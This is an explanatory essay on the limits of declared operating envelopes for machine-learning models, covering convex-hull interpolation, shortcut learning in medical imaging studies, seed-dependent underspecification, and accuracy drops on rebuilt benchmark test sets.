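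They count a new point as lying between the training points if it is in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those points. For numbers on a line, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull can be much smaller than the region covered by the ranges. If a clinic's patients are 150 to 190 cm tall and weigh 50 to 100 kg, an envelope written as a list of ranges includes someone who is 150 cm tall and weighs 100 kg, but that person is probably outside the hull because the heavy patients were mostly tall.

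With more dimensions there are more such unfamiliar combinations. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point is in the hull of the N training points tends to 1 if N stays above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N stays below it. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the threshold has 459 digits, while the training set has 50,000 pictures.

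Real pictures are not spread evenly, so the team also tested real data. They passed pictures through a trained network that represents each one internally as 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, picked at random, 92% of CIFAR-10 test pictures were in the hull of the training set. The share fell to 21% with twenty numbers and to practically none with thirty. Guérin and colleagues base their point that the covered region has no sharp edge on this work.

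Balestriero and colleagues argue that networks do well on test pictures outside the convex hull of the training data, so being inside it can't be what makes the networks right. But a maker who declares an operating envelope can't defend an untested case within it simply by pointing to tested cases on either side.

### Few directions, or better distances

One objection is that natural pictures may vary in comparatively few ways, since a random grid of pixels looks like static. This idea is known as the manifold hypothesis. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet pictures, with their 150,528 values, vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways. The number of examples needed to learn such a structure grows exponentially with that smaller number, not with the pixel count, which helps explain why training works.

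In the best case, a short list of attributes would then be enough. One old dataset consists of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, in which only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary. Those three numbers, stated exactly, determine the picture, so nothing is left to vary within a cell. ImageNet is far from this case. Splitting each of 26 directions into two values gives 67 million cells, and doing the same with 43 directions gives about 9 trillion. There is also no reason to expect the directions to have names like "weather".

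Estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on the face pictures, where the answer should be 3, and got results from 3.5 to 25.7. On pictures of handwritten ones, the results ranged from about 8 to 85. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that intrinsic dimension also differs between object classes, so a list of attributes long enough for one class may be too short for another.

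Another objection is that the hull of the pixels is the wrong thing to measure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports a suggestion by the AI researcher François Chollet that "between" should be measured along the curved surface on which the data lie. In the same way, the midpoint of a road joining two towns is between them, even though it is not on the straight line through the ground.

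Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. He took the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress them into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test pictures were inside the hull of the training set.

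Balestriero and colleagues had already warned against such compression. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which lies between the others, and flattened them with eight standard methods. In every resulting picture, many corners seemed to lie between others. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that his compressed numbers still support the right classifications, so they keep what the network uses. That is a fair answer for these simple networks, but it doesn't prove that the compressed hull is the "true" one.

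His more useful result for envelopes came from a 16-number version, in which only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network would be right. Distance to the nearest training example was a better predictor, and the network usually did well on pictures just outside the hull but close to an example. A computer can measure that distance for every input, so a monitor could use it. But the distance is between lists of internal numbers, so no hospital or driver could check it against a written condition.

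### Models of a simple physical law

Some models take measurements rather than images as input. A maker could train one to predict the temperature of a motor's windings from the load and the air temperature, and declare its envelope in those two quantities. Each pair of exact values then specifies a single input, and if the true relation is smooth, a good fit at the training points should also hold between them.

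Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove that for some functions it can hold even beyond the training range. Their theorem covers holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine the rest. Scale every input so that the training values run from −1 to 1, and suppose the model will be used from −ω to ω. Give each input i a number b_i, which is smaller the more smoothly the function varies with that input, and let ε be the function's overall smoothness allowance. For some p between 0 and 1, the b_i must shrink fast enough from one input to the next, and must satisfy

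(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · (b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

With m training examples and no noise, the largest error in the wider box then falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p). For p = 1/2, doubling the data roughly halves the error. Widening the ranges by 10% makes the first bracket about 2.8, and by 50% about 17, so the 50% widening is possible only for functions whose b_i have a sum about one-sixth as large.

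The guarantee covers every point in a box of plain ranges, as the cell argument requires. For any chosen error limit, the declared envelope therefore lies wholly inside the competence region once there is enough data. In experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with equations for fluid flow, the error outside the training range kept falling with more data, although more slowly than inside it.

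The guarantee depends on knowing from physics that the relation is this smooth, because a finite set of measurements is also consistent with a sudden jump between two of them, such as one caused by a cooling fan switching on. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network in a suitable family, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Finally, it assumes that the model's inputs are the quantities in the envelope, but the runway detector's inputs are pixels, which also depend on the paint, the light and the camera.

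## Shortcuts that work only while hidden correlations hold

If the lighting or the camera correlates with the right answer in a set of training pictures, a network can learn to rely on it. Its answers then depend on a correlation that the declared envelope doesn't mention. If that correlation breaks, the answers can become wrong while every declared condition still holds.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a family of such failures under the name shortcut learning. Some already had names, such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was really watching its questioner. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

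The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures indicated that people intended the network to use shape, and it learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed.

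### Why training rewards shortcuts

The loss, the score that training lowers, depends on a network's answers and not on how it reached them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could recognise a hospital from a metal marker visible in its X-rays. If that hospital has many pneumonia patients, answering "pneumonia" whenever the marker appears lowers the loss just as much as giving the same answers by examining the lungs. The usual training methods also favour simple rules, and the marker is easier to learn because it looks much the same in every X-ray, whereas pneumonia varies in place, size and density.

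Once the network relies on the marker, little error is left for training to correct. Let y be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let p be the network's predicted probability of sickness. With the usual loss (−log p for a sick patient and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one), each case pushes the network's raw score up or down in proportion to y − p. For a sick patient, y − p is 0.5 if the network starts at p = 0.5. If the marker alone has raised p to 0.99, y − p is 0.01, so the push is fifty times weaker, although the network has learned nothing about lungs.

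If the correlation is imperfect, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for some patients. These patients produce large errors during training, which discourage the network from relying on the shortcut alone, so it will often learn some real signs of disease as well. If the correlation is perfect, there are no such patients, and training does not discourage relying on the shortcut in this way.

Testing usually misses the problem because developers tend to split one pool of cases at random, so the marker appears with the disease in the test cases too. More data from the same sources contain the same correlation, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually offer shortcuts. Several rules may fit the data equally well, and networks trained in the same way can learn different ones.

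### A model that recognises only the machine

Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room. A hypothetical model outputs "sick" for X-rays from a portable machine and "healthy" for X-rays from a fixed one. Its declared envelope covers frontal chest X-rays of adults from either kind of machine. Two hospitals each use it on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients.

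| | Sick, portable | Sick, fixed | Healthy, portable | Healthy, fixed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Hospital B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

At hospital B the model does no better than chance, even though every patient there is inside the envelope. Both hospitals use the same model, so the competence region is the same. It consists of sick patients on portable machines and healthy patients on fixed machines, and fewer of hospital B's patients fall into it.

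The maker can't write that region into an envelope, because its description includes the diagnosis, which is what the doctor wants to find out. Listing the type of machine as an attribute doesn't help either, because the error rate for "portable" is 20% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. Dividing patients by both machine and diagnosis explains all of the error variance, since the model is always right or always wrong within each of the four cells, but nobody can sort a new patient into a cell without already knowing the diagnosis.

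In general, if a share π of the patients is sick, and portable machines image a share a of the sick and b of the healthy, then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b).

With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, this is ½ + (a − b)/2. It could fall below 50% at a hospital where portable machines mostly imaged healthy people. None of the three numbers is a property of any one patient.

### Pneumonia at two hospitals

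In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH.

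The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the image and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients reached an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where telling the hospitals apart is no help. At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, though this figure is imprecise because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images.

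The hospitals also differed in other ways, so Zech and colleagues built training sets in which only the pneumonia rates changed. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. A network trained with one hospital's rate about ten times the other's did better on new images from the two hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but it did no better on images from Indiana.

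Another network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Networks could also identify which department a Mount Sinai image came from, so a maker who added the hospital to the envelope would still leave out differences between its departments.

### Hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, asked how much information an X-ray contains about the patient and the hospital's process. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture, and used a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. The network turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The team condensed these to ten and fitted simple statistical models to predict 20 things from them: fracture, five patient traits, such as age and a recent fall,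 and 14 facts about hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the radiation dose.

All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for which of the two most common scanners was used, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. The hospital-process facts alone predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

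To find out what information the fracture model was using, the team paired each fracture image in the test set with a non-fracture image from a similar patient. As the pairs became more alike, fewer patient traits and process facts could predict which image showed a fracture.

| What the paired images had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
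| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also the hospital-process facts | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is consistent with guessing. Balancing age and sex, which a careful developer might try first, revealed almost nothing. An envelope that listed the four scanner manufacturers in the study would have covered every image in the table.

The model was weak. It was trained on only 572 fracture images, and the team had shrunk every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the finer fractures. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a stronger detector from Australia, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although there were fewer recorded facts to match on. This suggests that a network can learn to recognize the fracture itself if it has enough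 examples and the images are clear.

### COVID-19, and external tests that share the shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so source and diagnosis were perfectly correlated. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, which others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

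The team then trained new networks on the Spanish images, which they expected to contain fewer misleading differences because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-back Spanish images and poorly on the first collection. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also dropped when networks were tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so infections that weren't visible in the images can't explain the drop.

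X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The shoulders tended to be in the top corners of positive images, and moving them there in a negative image also raised the predicted odds.

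An external test can contain the same shortcut as the original data, so the usual remedy of testing at another hospital can fail. In the invented example, a test at a third hospital that used its portable machines as hospital A does would confirm the 80%. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in how patients were positioned appeared in both of their collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or the reverse, about as well in one collection as in the other. If more men than women have the disease at both sites, a network can score better at both by recognising men. Shortcuts therefore also explained part of the half of the performance that survived in the external test, and the team concluded that only a minority of the total came from real signs of disease.

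Cropping the letters out would not be enough, because images can also differ in contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole picture. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested for both in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the patients had a visible disease, the network could learn only sharpness. On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, it separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84. A second network, which could recognise only contrast, reached 0.81. On three other collections, both stayed close to 0.5.

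Zhang and colleagues also compared two ordinary COVID-19 detectors, and a buyer who looked only at internal scores would have picked the one that did worse on outside data. That detector, trained on COVIDx, had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. They trained the other on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals in the same months, and its AUC was 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside collections.

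### Large pretrained models

These networks are small by current standards. A foundation model is a large network trained on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses, so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. Several now exist for pathology, trained on images of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences are visible in the images.

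*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models on about 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the hospital a patch came from could be identified from a model's internal numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classed a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692 according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study.

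The numbers a model computes from an image can sometimes be used to identify the hospital, but this doesn't prove that its diagnoses depend on the hospital, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence directly in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They trained a small classifier on top of each of six pathology foundation models for four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant skin tumours. Each task used slides from two hospitals. They varied how strongly diagnosis was correlated with hospital in the training slides, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each diagnosis from one hospital only). In the test slides, V was always 0. For comparison, Hospital A's portable machines have a V of 0.6, and the first COVID-19 collection has a V of 1.

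Accuracy fell as V rose, across models and tasks. Averaged over the full range of V and all four tasks, the best combination of model and classifier got 85% right and the worst 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of that gap reflects ordinary differences in skill, since the average includes the results at V = 0. The team also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical offset from the data. It made 34 of the 48 combinations of model, classifier and task worse. If most cancers in the training set come from one hospital, removing that hospital's offset can also remove some of the signal for cancer.

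*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* provides more favourable evidence. It tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Some of the foundation models performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model may tolerate an unfamiliar stain and still rely on stain if it correlated with the diagnosis in training.

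The evidence for large chest X-ray models is more limited. *RoentMod* (2025) used edited real X-rays to test models that report several conditions at once, and found indications that the models take shortcuts. Its explanation is that conditions often occur together, so training on all of them can teach a model to use the signs of one as evidence for another.

### If the correlation is stable

A hospital might reply that it doesn't care how the model works, because if its portable machines will always image 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the model's true accuracy there is 80%. Badgeley and colleagues accept a version of this. They argue that a system that acts entirely on its own can benefit from facts about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows it is using them.

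The reply is right about average accuracy, but the average doesn't show which patients the model gets wrong. At hospital A the model misses every sick patient who was well enough to walk to the X-ray room, and repeating the X-ray there would give the same answer. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a worse case. Many training images of a collapsed lung show a chest drain because they were taken after treatment began. A model that relied on the drain could keep a high average for years while doing worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

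A doctor using the model may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose sick and healthy patients are equally common at hospital A, and a portable image makes the odds of sickness 4 to 1, or 80%. If the doctor knows about the machine and treats the model's prediction of "sick" as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%, even though the model has added no information. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with their fracture model and the patients' traits, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss was small, but their image model was already weak.

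Even where these drawbacks are acceptable, the maker has to declare that the correlation holds. If equal numbers of patients are sick and healthy, the invented model is at least 75% accurate only when a − b ≥ 0.5, meaning that the share of sick patients X-rayed on portable machines exceeds the share of healthy patients X-rayed on them by at least 50 percentage points. This condition applies to the population, so a monitor that examines one image at a time cannot check it. The population can also suddenly stop meeting it. If hospital A decided to X-ray everyone at the bedside, a and b would both become 1 and the accuracy would drop to 50%, even with the same patients, machines and model.

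To check the condition, the hospital needs patients whose diagnosis it has confirmed by other means. With 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, an observed difference of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.71, which is not quite enough to establish 0.5. Someone must also identify the shortcut first, and few people would have thought to declare a correlation between COVID-19 and the sharpness of an X-ray. Automated searches for groups of failures can suggest candidates. But a hospital with 200 confirmed cases can instead run the model on them and count the errors. This works even for shortcuts nobody has identified, but the result holds only while the hospital's mix of patients and its use of the machines stay the same as in those cases.

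## Models trained alike that differ on conditions nobody tested

Which shortcut a network learns can depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A random-number generator produces both, starting from a number called the seed, which the developer sets. Two runs with the same data and design but different seeds produce different networks.

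D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Ordinary testing gives the developer no reason to prefer one of these models, so customers get whichever one the training run happened to produce.

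The paper's simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers. Each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 1.25 and D = 1 grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 10. But in the model, the first peaks with about 2% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 36%. A program that fits the early counts can end up with either pair, depending on where its search starts.

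### Ten readers of retinal photographs

The team looked for underspecification in neural networks by retraining the same system several times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail. After confirming that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, they compared them on stress tests, sets of cases chosen to probe a particular condition. If every model gets worse by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data. If some get much worse than others, the training procedure doesn't determine how the models behave under that condition.

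One of the systems checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a kind of eye damage. The team took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They ran this second stage ten times, changing only its random starting values. The training images came from four types of camera. The stress test had 287 images from a fifth type, and the ordinary test set had 3,712 images.

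The ten AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. A smaller test set adds some variation by itself, because a few odd images can shift the score. The team estimated the sampling error of each spread to account for this, and the difference was still significant (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

They also published calibration curves for two of the ten models. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. The two curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different on the new fifth one. If a clinic with that camera referred every patient above a fixed risk, the number it referred could differ considerably depending on which model it had. With curves for only two models, it is hard to say how typical such a large difference is.

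This result supports listing equipment in envelopes. An envelope limited to the four cameras would have excluded the images on which the models diverged, while one defined as "retinal photographs" would have included them.

The evidence is weaker for differences within conditions that the training data cover. The team also trained ten classifiers of skin conditions and compared their accuracy on four skin types. Only one skin type showed more variation between models than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03, 798 images). Four independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11% of the time.

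### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and tested them on pictures that others had artificially damaged, at the strongest of five levels. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures. The BiT copies shared that initial training and differed only in their further training on ImageNet. The standard deviations below, in percentage points, measure how much the copies differ.

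| Test pictures | ResNet-50 average accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 22 times as much on pixelated pictures as on undamaged ones. Across different designs, models with higher ordinary scores also tend to do better on new data, but among these copies the ordinary score was a poor predictor of which would do best on damaged pictures.

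Heavy pixelation is an extreme condition, and a sensible maker would not include it in the declared envelope of a classifier that gets four out of five such pictures wrong. On brightened pictures, which the copies still classified correctly more than half the time, the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.3 points.

### How equal scores can hide different weaknesses

The same paper includes a mathematical result about a simplified two-layer network. The first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second. As the network and the data grow, any two random choices of the first layer lead to the same error on ordinary data. But for each network, adding a particular small change to every input roughly triples the error. That change hardly affects a network with a different random first layer, which is vulnerable to a different change.

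The weak direction therefore depends on chance during training, and you can't infer it from the ordinary error. But someone has to calculate a harmful shift from the network's weights, as with an adversarial example, and an arbitrary shift would probably do little harm. The theorem shows that networks with equal error can have different weaknesses, but only experiments can show whether fog or a new camera exposes them.

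### Equal averages, different cases

Jordan (2023) found in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that the seed hardly affects average accuracy on data similar to the training data. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Some seeds passed 95%, but high scores hardly carried over to other pictures. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

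Most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. Suppose a share ε_i of the networks gets picture i wrong, and errors on different pictures are independent. Chance alone then gives the accuracy on n pictures a variance of

(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

For CIFAR-10 this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences between networks. Jordan got a similar figure, 0.034 points, for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. But on a collection of sketches of the same kinds of object, it was 0.257 points.

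Retraining will barely change the error rate if the cases in use resemble those in training and testing, which helps a maker who promises only an average. But the networks can still be right about different cases. Only 36.2% of the 60,000 networks recognised one particular CIFAR-10 test picture, so whether that picture is in a network's competence region depends on the seed.

Models trained alike can also disagree about patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of four networks on five kinds of medical image, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies of one network that classified blood cells disagreed on 1.2% of the test images, while the copies of one that classified breast ultrasounds disagreed on 50%. This measure is strict because it counts an image as a disagreement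 even if only one copy gave a different answer, and the ultrasound models had only 546 training images.

### A speech recogniser trained six times

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a recent study of speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found much larger differences in averages. They adapted an existing model, Granite-Speech-2B, six times from the same starting weights, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The seed therefore mainly affected the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off at each training step.

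On held-out audiobooks, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. An envelope declared as "recorded English speech" would cover both collections, but a maker who chose the model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks would have shipped the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

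On another collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, varied by 4.68 points across the six models, but the usual 95% interval for a single model was only 1.76 points wide. That interval measures uncertainty about the tested model, and a retrained model's error rate can easily fall outside it.

Adapting the model with 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect but did not remove it. Three runs of a version about four times as large still differed by 2.66 points on Common Voice.

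### One envelope, many models

A motor's rating applies to a design, because motors built to the same design differ only slightly. Copies of a trained model are identical, so a test of one applies to all of them. But retraining can produce a model with different weaknesses, even if the design, the data and the declared envelope stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test describes an individual trained model, and that claims about a design or training method require testing models trained from several random seeds.

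An envelope can guarantee right answers from a training recipe only if it lies inside the competence region of every model the recipe might produce. Even the weaker claim that most runs will pass a certain stress test takes many runs to support. If a quarter of all runs failed, ten in a row would still pass about 6% of the time. A maker needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests publishing such an upper bound on the failure rate next to a product's declared accuracy.

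A maker can avoid much of the problem by testing the exact model it sells, but it has to repeat the tests after each update. In the United States, makers of medical devices can have some updates approved in advance. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a company with an approved plan can make the software changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The plan can include retraining and sets the criteria the new version must meet. If those criteria only require an average score on the old mix of cases, a retrained model could pass and still do worse under some conditions within the unchanged envelope.

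This may not have happened often yet. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

Comparing the old and new versions case by case reveals more than comparing averages. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Developers can train for a higher score, but that tends to reduce the overall improvement from an update. *ELODI* (2022) notes that the new model makes some of the new errors with high confidence, so they are not confined to borderline cases.

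### Narrowing the set of possible models

An ensemble, a group of models trained with different seeds, can reveal some answers that depend on chance. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten models and gave an answer only when all agreed, leaving the other cases for a doctor. This improved accuracy on the answered cases and usually made the answers more stable. But on some chest X-rays all the models made the same mistake, which a check for agreement cannot detect.

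Averaging the predictions of all 50 ResNet-50 copies was more accurate than using any single copy on ordinary pictures, but the best single copy did better on pixelated ones. A maker who tests for pixelation can pick that copy. However, success on one stress test is often a poor predictor of success on another. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated across 100 language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Makers therefore need a separate test for each condition, and they can only test for conditions they have thought of.

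Makers can also build a requirement into the design. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares ordinary networks with networks whose structure guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output with it. In a simulated pushing task, the networks with this guarantee did better at unfamiliar angles across five independently trained pairs. The method requires stating the desired property mathematically, which is easier for rotation than for "works on any retinal camera".

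Large pretrained models may vary less because developers adapt them from the same starting weights. Two BiT copies disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, while two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0%. But on low-contrast pictures, BiT varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50. Results for chest X-ray models are also mixed. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), the AUCs of two pretrained models had standard deviations of at most 0.001 across three further fine-tuning seeds, but another model's was 0.014.

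Those experiments varied only the last stage of training, but the pretrained model also comes from one random run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated pretraining 278 times with small networks that learned about the positions of cities. The final losses were all within a 5% band. After fine-tuning on a new task, the networks' accuracy on combinations of cities missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. The setting was artificial, but the results suggest that products built on the same pretrained model could share a weakness that repeated fine-tuning would not reveal.

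*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of language model, all trained on ordinary text. Average accuracy was similar across runs of the same size, apart from two outliers among the largest models. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and pretraining a leading system ten times for such a comparison would be extremely expensive.

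## Accuracy drops on faithful copies of benchmark test sets

A maker tests a model on one set of cases, and customers then use it on others that fit the same description. Researchers can imitate this by rebuilding a well-known test set. They follow the original written procedure, so the new cases match the old ones on every stated attribute, and then test existing models on the copy. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, either the old score was inflated or the description left out something that affects the models' answers.

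### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two test sets that researchers had used for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the larger collection its makers had used and matched the search keywords within each class. Two graduate students then labelled the pictures following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The new CIFAR-10 set held 2,000 pictures and the new ImageNet set held 10,000.

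Every classifier did worse on the copies, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the old scores predicted the new ones closely:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

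ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts. If A is accuracy, then

A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(old source)] + [A(old source) − A(new source)] + [A(new source) − A(new test)].

"Source" here means the full distribution a test set comes from. The last bracket is sampling error, which for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set. Each extra point on the old test came with more than a point on the new one, whereas the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures if tuning had inflated the scores. A constant penalty from tuning across all models would still fit the data, but the team considered the middle bracket, which is the difference between the pictures themselves, the most likely cause.

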